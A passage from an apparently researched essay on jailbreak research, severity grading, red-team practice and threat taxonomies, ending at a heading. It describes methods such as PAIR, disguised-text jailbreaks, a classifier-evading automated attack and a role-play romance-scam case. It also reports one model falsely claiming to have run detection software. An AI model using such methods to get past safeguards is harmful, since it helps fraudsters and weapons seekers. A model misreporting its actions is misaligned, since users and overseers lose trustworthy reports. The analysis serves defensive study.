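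Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. One was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something such as generate campaign materials, and a model could truthfully say yes without producing anything. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, and treated it as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat the company's ban.

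Ten requests from one list cannot show how common the problem is, but they support Evtimov's complaint at ICML that many benchmarks don't match the industry's current policies. A trust and safety team could do little with these results, because its own policy may allow most of the answers.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

A model can also agree to a plainly harmful request and then answer it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this. Judging a set of bomb instructions takes expertise, and without a version of the model that never refuses, nobody knows how good its instructions could have been. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic so that it was about bombs or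 drug deals, which triggered the refusals the model already had. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The calculation leaves out questions that the jailbroken model still refused. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

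The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. PAIR, which uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt, reduced it the most, by up to 92% in mathematics, while some others had almost no effect on it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that attackers would not avoid the loss by using better models.

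Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about better models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and five came from expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes. The other eight were already public. Most of the jailbreaks therefore came from people attacking safeguards in commercial use.

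The team used five sets of multiple-choice questions that test biological knowledge and reasoning. The questions were harmless and stood in for dangerous ones. For every jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of putting the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. It did the same without a jailbreak, so the extra tries helped both sides of the comparison. The table shows the weakest model and the strongest one, which ran with its maximum reasoning effort:

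| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge relevant to bioweapons (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

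On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguise the text in some way, and Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, often failed to decipher it and so couldn't work on the biology. Opus 4.6 kept nearly all its accuracy on four of the five problem sets and lost about a quarter on the cloning problems.

An average over 28 jailbreaks may make the threat look smaller than it is, because an attacker needs only one good method. One of the 28, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, it got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past Anthropic's classifier. Most of the other 27 would not get past the classifier, so their effect on accuracy matters little for the models it protects.

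Both studies found attacks that barely reduced the quality of a model's answers, so a developer cannot assume that a jailbroken model will answer poorly. They disagree about whether more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of the same generation of Llama, while Zhu and colleagues compared newer Claude models of widely differing ability. The Anthropic study also included no attacks like PAIR, so it cannot show whether a stronger model would have kept more of its ability under the attacks that reduced answer quality most in 2025.

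Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets. This result is relevant to actual misuse, since four in five of the banned accounts in Anthropic's cyberattack study had used a coding agent. But the team had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might adapt them better. With the disguised jailbreaks, the agent also often reverted to plain text, which a monitoring program would probably have detected.

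The study covers only Claude models and assumes that drops in performance on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Its advice is cautious, though, and isn't favorable to Anthropic's own safeguards: developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

### How practitioners judge severity

Even an accurate answer may not be harmful, because it may contain nothing an attacker couldn't find in a library. If the requests and conditions in a test resemble those of real attackers, the success rate can help estimate how many attacks will succeed, but not how much damage each one will do.

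People who handle jailbreak reports therefore ask other questions about a model's answer, such as whether it breaks the company's policy, whether an attacker could use it, and how much uplift it gives. Uplift is how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. An answer can be serious by one of these measures and minor by another. Four hundred fake reviews break any sensible fraud policy, and the hotel owner could post them immediately, but they give him little uplift because he could have written them himself or used another model.

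*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale grades such cases. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent, and a dangerous answer can do the reverse. They then score the answer by what the user would still have to do to carry out an attack. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target.

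The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. If the model supplies a working scanner that an attacker could also use, the finding is medium when the user asked for help checking their own code and critical when the user named a target. Scale also writes requests on the same topic in four ways to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. It counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

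In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

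The gap between 44% and less than 1% is probably too large for a judge's mistakes to explain, but these attack success rates still have the usual weaknesses. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, so a violation could be anything from a modest hint to a finished weapon. Scale advises graders to score a conversation as a whole because three partial answers can add up to a working tool. This test could not detect that, since each prompt was a single message. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if readers think they need it.

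Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks themselves, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. It covers only cyberattacks and scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
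- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Anthropic adds the scores, as it does when rating the risk of accounts. However, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets an overall score of 0, whatever its other scores. Staff may raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

Uplift depends on what else is available, so the rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw, but its attack success rate would be the same as in 2021.

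The draft is also awkward for academic work, because publishing a jailbreak may raise its severity. A method that is already public gets the full score for being easy to obtain.

Other scales put more weight on how widely a jailbreak works. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty company 0DIN, scores an attack by how many models and companies it affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), 0DIN's scoring also measures how much prohibited content the model produces. An attack that got ten models to repeat well-known facts about a banned drug could do well on these measures and still score 0 for uplift on a scale like Anthropic's. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares to CVSS, the system security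 teams use to rate software flaws.

A severity rating comes closer to measuring harm than a success rate does, but outsiders may find it harder to check. Two experts can disagree about what an attacker could have done without the model, and the answer may depend on confidential information. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading reported jailbreaks by opaque rubrics and asks them to publish their criteria. If a company grades a researcher's report as low severity, the researcher may have no way to find out why.

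## Who takes part in red teaming

How serious a jailbreak seems can depend on the job of the person judging it. Studies of red teaming often call their participants "practitioners", but the word covers three kinds of work:

- Dataset builders write or collect the harmful requests that researchers use to test models.
- Product red teamers attack a particular model or application, usually for the organisation that makes it.
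- Trust and safety staff deal with people who are misusing a service now.

Suppose a travel website adds a chatbot. A dataset builder who has never heard of the website may have written 50 requests for fake hotel reviews. A product red teamer spends the week before launch trying to get the chatbot to write such reviews. Three months later, someone in trust and safety finds a hotel owner who has posted 400 of them and must decide whether to close his account. All three know something about fake reviews, but only the trust and safety worker has dealt with a person who wanted them.

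Researchers have interviewed the first two groups more directly than the third. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues spoke to dataset builders. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who mostly tested their own organisations' products. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) studied people who attacked models before most of these jobs existed.

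| Study | People it reached | Closest group |
|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 people, mostly active in online discussions of jailbreaks | None of the three |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 people who had created or reused public datasets | Dataset builders |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 people at companies, universities and government projects in China | Product red teamers, with some university researchers |
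| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Microsoft's red team, describing its own work | Product red teamers |
| Kelley and colleagues | 43 experts from companies, civil society and universities | Trust and safety staff, in part |

Some research combines the views of different groups. For *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, interviewed experts, talked to firms with red teaming experience and joined some exercises. This gives a broad view of red teaming, but readers interested in what trust and safety staff think would have to separate their views from everyone else's.

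### Before red teaming was a job

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

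The participants had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on red teaming because the participants were looking for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand and built on one another's prompts. The participants also had what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try things without understanding why they worked. Most acted out of curiosity or for fun, and some also worried about the harm models might do.

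The red teaming community was fairly open. A few enthusiasts kept public collections of jailbreaks, and model developers used these collections too because they urgently needed people who could find weaknesses.

The definition partly follows from how the researchers chose their participants. They were interested in manual attacks and looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, so they were unlikely to meet a fraudster. They also acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The study is good evidence about why hobbyists and researchers attacked models in 2022, but weak evidence about the people trust and safety teams investigate.

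Software has since taken over much of the manual work, at least in published research. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Of these, 190 were automated and 38 were manual.

### People who build the datasets

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public repositories for red-teaming datasets and papers, and found 107 that met their criteria. Universities produced 39 of these on their own and 34 with companies. Companies alone produced 19, and open-source communities produced 15. The researchers invited 76 of the creators, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars or citations.

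Twenty-two people accepted the invitation, including only three of the 16 invited from industry. Of the 22, 15 were PhD students and one was in high school. All had a background in computer science, and none is listed as trust and safety staff.

Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search problem. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the task is to find the ones that make a model fail. This view naturally leads people to care about the attack success rate and how much of the space the search has covered. The other two came from language processing and treated it as a classification problem, much like detecting hate speech.

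Ten participants reused existing datasets and so adopted their creators' ideas of harm. One picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it. Another chose mostly requests for illegal advice, which seemed to them more important and more straightforward than fake news about celebrities. A team that handles scams might disagree, since fraudsters often use fake celebrity endorsements.

People who built a dataset from scratch had to make similar choices. One participant's team wanted to test models for stigmas, so it asked people and read papers about them. It then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That selection may suit an American product, but a company in another country could easily reuse the dataset without knowing about it.

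Reusing datasets also spreads their mistakes. One participant found that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, were rewordings of one another, and another made a similar complaint about AdvBench. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Repetition can distort an attack's success rate. If 60 of 100 requests are versions of the same one, a developer who trains a model to refuse that request could cut the rate by up to 60 percentage points without making the model safer in any other way.

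Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the participants overlooked the length of conversations, the users and the context. Nineteen of the 22 focused on single messages, which supports Evtimov's complaint that researchers neglect attacks spread over several turns. Most also assessed harm to people in general and did not consider children or older people separately.

Context made some requests hard to classify. One participant, who was doing research abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's. Two others were unsure whether a model had failed by supplying an Ed Sheeran lyric. Trust and safety teams face the same uncertainty, but they have a written company policy and lawyers who can interpret it.

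None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Experts from other fields could have helped. One participant said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional.

Practical problems explain part of this. Human evaluators are hard to recruit, and one participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's API after the company flagged its experiments as violating the terms of use. The lab was generating harmful content to study it, and OpenAI's safeguards may have had no way to distinguish the lab from a customer generating such content for worse reasons. Companies can therefore end up treating academics who want to improve their safeguards as attackers.

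The study excluded datasets on code and security exploits, so it does not cover people who build tests for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are the kind of misuse in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts.

### Red teams inside organisations

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, ten of whom worked for technology companies, including two at firms that other organisations hire for red teaming. Five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

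The university researchers had more freedom, and most had no fixed subject. One was interested in giving a model a written set of principles that its developer could change when laws or values changed. Two said that researchers like them reported their findings directly to regulators, which companies largely avoided doing.

Company staff often worked within narrow limits. One participant monitored an AI system that writes comments beneath people's posts on a large social network. His team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Of all the participants, he came closest to ordinary content moderation. A government project invited another participant, a specialist in risk management, to test its chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the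 chatbot would repeat any of them.

A keyword list makes the result easy to check, but the test misses harmful answers that avoid the listed words. Some terms may also be on the list because they embarrass the authorities, not because they endanger anybody.

In traditional security exercises, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. Several participants did both. One spent his days reading about new threats, designing and carrying out attacks, and writing reports that suggested improvements. Combining the roles can get a weakness fixed quickly, but another participant thought it made red teamers less creative. If they know how their colleagues trained a model, they tend to look for weaknesses where those colleagues already expect them.

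The timing of tests caused more serious problems. Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, fixing a basic flaw may mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win.

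Another participant's team tested weather-forecasting software and found that they could pause the sensors and generate false reports of disasters. The team added some entertaining details to the reports, and managers at first thought they might be useful for promotion on social media. Once the managers understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. In an experiment, this would have counted as a successful attack, but nobody inside the organisation wanted to hear about it.

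Ren and colleagues call this obstacle organisational resistance. They distinguish it from inertia, where a team keeps to familiar tests and so finds little, and from "mediocracy", where an organisation deals only with the worst problems to satisfy a regulator. In an example of mediocracy, an engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out as long as others were worse.

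Red teamers also had little authority. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, women gradually took over the testing of AI-generated pornography after male colleagues objected or left, because managers considered women more likely to stay. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. Content moderators on trust and safety teams have long faced similar conditions.

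The study gives the red teamers' side. The managers who supposedly wanted the blue team to win might have described events differently, and several of the most striking findings rest on one person's account. Government keyword lists may matter more in China than elsewhere, but testing late makes fixes expensive in any country. Microsoft's red team had a better experience with the outdated video software, which the developers updated, although Microsoft chose which cases to publish.

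Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, propose that red teams question a project before anything is built, beginning with whether it needs AI at all. They would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the relevant field. They also want organisations to track each finding until the problem is fixed and the fix checked, because otherwise red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) similarly argues that testers should examine the organisation behind a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's answers. These are sensible responses to what Ren and colleagues' participants described. But a company that silences its red team a week before launch could also ignore it a year before launch, when the team would have less evidence for its concerns.

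### Outsiders and their influence

Companies also bring in people from outside, but these people have influence only if they can help decide what to test or if the company changes something because of what they find.

OpenAI has used external red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that the company's own teams generally set the first priorities, because they know the model best. The external red teamers can then narrow or widen the scope. OpenAI also selects the participants, writes their instructions and decides which version of the model they may use.

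Outside testers found a type of request that got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Others noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then developed safeguards and a test for this. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI based automated tests on the testers' prompts, which it could easily repeat on later versions.

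This is the best evidence of outsiders' influence in any of the programmes described here, but OpenAI chose the examples and does not say how many findings it set aside. Its staff decide whether a reported answer breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and want outsiders to specify thresholds for the risks that red teaming uncovers. That would give outsiders more influence.

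The choice of version also affects what outsiders can learn about trust and safety work:

| Version of the model | What outsiders can test | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early, without safeguards | What the model is able to do | Nearly everything that will protect the finished service |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Refusals | Filters and other protection around the model |
| Before release, with all technical safeguards | Refusals and some of the protection around the model | Enforcement of policies, and the response to abuse |
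| After release | The service as customers use it | Any chance to fix a problem before customers encounter it |

An expert who tests a model only before release may never encounter the account monitoring and bans that a trust and safety team relies on. OpenAI says it enforces some of its policies through these measures.

Instructions can further limit what outsiders contribute. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a detailed description of one risk. An expert on romance scams may have little to add if the instructions mention only chemical weapons. The person who writes the instructions largely decides which harms an exercise can find, regardless of who takes part.

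Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, for example, the least detailed version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried every prompt on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

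The least and most detailed versions of the instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm explicitly did worse. The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because the original instructions came from only five exercises and differed in many other ways. The attackers were also language models, and people might respond differently because a human expert can ignore poor instructions.

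Microsoft's newest programme, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), gives outsiders more independence. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the company's AI red team announced it on 27 July 2026 in the Microsoft post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The post concedes that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, and that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills it needs.

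Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs can decide what to study, including questions unrelated to Microsoft's products. This protects their independence, but it also means that the company has made no commitment to act on what they find. The programme's second part is a network of researchers and regional experts who would join Microsoft's red teaming directly, which could bring outsiders closer to product decisions. The company was still building this network in July. The announcement includes no findings or fixes.

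The gifts may be modest. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's lab. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. Tseng studies digital safety and technology's role in people's relationships, which is closer to trust and safety work than most jailbreak papers are. She was also a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research before she joined the university in spring 2026. Her experience there probably makes collaboration easier, but it also means that the company already knew her work.

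Trust and safety staff joined academics, regulators and people from civil society in a red teaming workshop at TrustCon 2025, a conference for trust and safety professionals. Weedon, Skeadas and Amos (2025), who helped to organise the workshop, describe it in *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*. The organisers explained some techniques and supplied sample prompts. Participants then tried to get harmful or misleading answers from chatbots playing a therapist and a history tutor.

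The models consistently refused openly harmful requests but did worse when a request was dangerous only in context. One participant, playing a person with depression, asked for the tallest buildings in New York City and received a list of landmarks. When other participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had responded appropriately began to give explicit, unsolicited advice about infidelity.

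Participants had real freedom within the two scenarios, and they practised turning their findings into recommendations for lawyers, product teams and managers. But Weedon and colleagues report no product changes as a result. They also observe that a company would not regard some of the harms as risks to itself. A trust and safety specialist could recognise such a harm immediately and still fail to persuade an employer to spend money on it.

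### The case for experts from other fields

The GDELT Project, which analyses news from around the world, argues in *GenAI, Disinformation & The Critical Importance Of Applied Real World LLM Red Teaming* that companies rely too much on trust and safety specialists. It says the same specialists and academics test models along similar lines and suffer from groupthink. It would rather companies worked with people who use the models every day on real material.

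Its evidence is a single story. While testing a leading model, the GDELT Project asked whether various images were deepfakes. The model labeled genuine pictures of some politicians as fake and deepfakes of others as authentic. It also falsely reported having run detection software. The company, which the GDELT Project does not name, treated the report as urgent, then discovered that a large group of academics, consultants and trust and safety experts had tested this scenario and concluded that the problem could not occur. The GDELT Project says it found the problem in less than a minute.

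If the story is accurate, it shows that a distinguished panel can miss an obvious fault. But the GDELT Project gives no count of what each group found or missed, so the story is not evidence that trust and safety specialists are worse at finding faults than other people. The panel also included people from several fields, so it is unclear why trust and safety deserves most of the blame.

A simpler explanation is that the panel tried too few prompts. By the GDELT Project's own account, nobody had checked whether the answers changed from one politician to another. Better instructions might have fixed that without changing who took part. But people who work with news images every day are more likely to think of the question, and they would ask it without meaning to attack the model. The fault would have misled an ordinary user who only wanted to check a picture, and Microsoft's red team says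 most safety research neglects such users.

### What trust and safety staff use

There appears to be no published survey of which jailbreak findings trust and safety staff use. The workshops by Kelley and colleagues come closest, but they dealt with the effects of generative AI in general.

Without such a survey, nobody outside the companies can say how often a jailbreak paper changes what a trust and safety team does. Staff might ignore the papers completely, or they might depend on them without knowing it. For example, an engineer in another department might have used a paper's prompts to train the filter that sends them suspicious accounts. Similarly, an investigator who receives a report based on Microsoft's PyRIT has no particular reason to know that an attack in it came from an academic paper.

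A useful survey would therefore have to include both the engineers who build filters and the staff who review accounts. It could ask them to name the last jailbreak finding that changed a rule, a filter or an investigation, and whether it came from a paper, a colleague, an online forum or a banned customer. Getting answers might be difficult, since companies keep their enforcement methods confidential. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to talk, and only three agreed, even though all 16 had already published a dataset or a paper.

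## Whether researchers and practitioners classify threats the same way

Researchers and trust and safety staff may use different names for the same event, which would make a survey of both groups difficult to word. For example, a researcher might correctly classify an event by its method, as role play, while an investigator might correctly classify it by the crime, as romance fraud.

A threat taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for attacks, harms or attackers' behaviour. The taxonomies people apply to AI misuse sort four different things:

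- attack techniques, or how somebody got the model to comply
- harms, or what damage the answer could do
- policy violations, or which of a company's rules the user broke
- behaviour over a whole operation, from preparation to profit

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam, and it refuses. He then asks it to play a lonely engineer looking for love, and it writes 600 messages. He sends them from 40 fake profiles on a dating app, gets the people who reply to switch to a private messaging service, and persuades three of them to send him cryptocurrency.

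### Attack techniques

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, built a taxonomy of techniques from earlier papers and a red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome. In the challenge, 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their tasks included getting the model to show ethnic bias and to reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations, roughly one every four minutes per student, so the data can hardly contain the slow projects that Anthropic found in its records.

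The team labelled the conversations by hand and sorted the techniques into seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation (such as claiming to be an administrator), persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. The scammer's prompt is "role play", part of the impersonation family. Earlier papers called roughly the same family "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization", so researchers don't always use the same terms as each other either.

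Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies and arranged the attacks differently. They first divide attacks by whether the attacker has access only to the public interface or also to the model's internal workings. Attacks through the public interface fall into five groups: changing the prompt, searching automatically for a better one, getting another language model to help, working over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses of models. They classify role play as exploiting a weakness, and hiding a purpose behind a story as changing the prompt. The scammer arguably did both, and they would give his prompt both labels. Another review they discuss classifies each method only by its dominant mechanism, so two reviews of the same papers could report different amounts of role play.

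A technique's category is also a poor predictor of how well it works. When Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models, excluding a single method could reverse which of two categories performed better. If a company reads that role-play attacks are the most successful, that result may be due to one unusually effective role-play attack.

Practitioners still have reason to record techniques, because different techniques call for different defences. Rawat and colleagues, whose *Attack Atlas* classifies single-message attacks, point out that a classifier trained on meaning can often spot elaborate role play, while a simple rule can catch a malicious web address. A service that accepts only short English sentences may not need a defence against encoded text.

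Researchers define even the word "jailbreak" differently, which changes what they count. *Attack Atlas* defines a jailbreak as an attack that gets past the safeguards and causes an unsafe answer, while for Hong and colleagues, a jailbreak prompt only has to attempt to break the rules. If the chatbot had refused to play the engineer, the scammer's prompt would have been a jailbreak only by Hong and colleagues' definition.

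### Harms and policy violations

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, sorts the prompts in its AILuminate safety test by type of harm. The first version, from December 2024, had 12 hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. Romance fraud, drug dealing and hacking all count as non-violent crimes, so the label is of little use to a fraud team.

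Giarrusso and colleagues criticise many filters for relying on harm categories of this sort. When a conversation gradually steers a model astray, the early messages contain nothing harmful, so these filters have little to detect until the attack has nearly succeeded. A filter that recognises the steering might detect the attack sooner. This is a good argument for recording techniques alongside harms, but hardly for dropping harms, because a novelist and a scammer may steer a model in exactly the same way.

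A usage policy classifies threats and sets consequences for them. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, and separately prohibits abuse of the platform, which includes jailbreaking and evading a ban with another account. A scammer who jailbreaks the model to defraud people breaks both rules and could lose his account for either. But the policy binds only Anthropic's customers. A company that sells artificial companions might reasonably allow invented personas that a dating app would ban, so the two companies could classify the same message differently without either being wrong.

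### Attackers' behaviour

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, the database that Anthropic used to classify its 832 banned accounts. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacking organisations' computer systems.

Several ATT&CK entries fit the dating scam, although ATT&CK mainly concerns attacks on organisations. One covers obtaining AI tools, and another covers setting up accounts. In March 2026, MITRE created an entry for written content. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) defines such content broadly enough to include social media personas and the stories that sustain them. The entry applies whether a person or a model does the writing.

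According to the same entry, much of this writing happens where the target organisation cannot see it. An AI company, by contrast, can read the messages as the model writes them but may never learn who received them. The dating app can see the profiles and the messages sent on its platform, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange may see only the payment. Each organisation wants categories for the part it can observe.

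MITRE's other database, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. It changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for version 5.0.0, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. Version 5.0.0 introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. The rating "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and higher ratings require stronger evidence. A security team can therefore separate laboratory results from better-established threats without discarding either. MITRE (2026) has also begun to write exercises in which defenders rehearse ATLAS attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

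The security group OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models, including prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and supply chain weaknesses. The list is for developers, so it classifies software weaknesses more than attackers' behaviour.

ATLAS and OWASP don't clearly separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. MITRE's *Direct*, the ATLAS entry for direct prompt injection, includes a user who misuses a model to generate harmful content, so it covers the scammer. An earlier version of OWASP's entry, *LLM01*, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a direct injection as any user's prompt that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, even by accident. Willison would not call the scammer's prompt an injection, because it doesn't mix a developer's trusted text with a stranger's.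 Anyone who adds up "prompt injection" incidents from several sources needs to check which meaning each source uses.

For fraud, MITRE published a separate framework called F3 in April 2026. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that ATT&CK had no place for much of what fraudsters do after they get in. Five of F3's seven tactics come from ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defense evasion and execution. The other two are positioning (collecting or manipulating data to prepare for the fraud) and monetization (turning stolen assets into money the fraudster can use).

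### The dating scam in each taxonomy

An analyst who recorded the invented scam in each of these taxonomies might end up with this:

| Taxonomy | Likely entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues' techniques | Role play, in the impersonation family | The purpose of the messages, and the fact that there were 600 |
| MLCommons hazards | Non-violent crimes | The role play, and the kind of crime |
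| Anthropic's usage policy | Fraud, and abuse of the platform | Which jailbreak worked, and what happened to the victims |
| ATT&CK | Obtaining AI tools, establishing accounts, written content, financial theft | The model's first refusal, and how the scammer got round it |
| F3 | Resource development, execution, monetization | Probably the use of AI, since F3 classifies actions and not tools |

An engineer who wants to improve refusals needs to know which technique the user used, and an investigator deciding whether to close the account needs to know which policy the user violated. The exchange that handled the cryptocurrency would find F3 most useful. Translating one label into another cannot restore a missing detail. If the AI company stores only "fraud", an engineer cannot find out later how many of its fraud cases involved role play.

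The entries also depend on what the analyst can see. Someone grading the 600 messages one at a time, without the original request, might well assign no hazard to most of them. In the real case of the dating studio, there was no refusal to bypass and perhaps no jailbreak to classify, so a researcher who collected cases by technique could easily leave out the operation entirely.

### AI-run operations and ATT&CK

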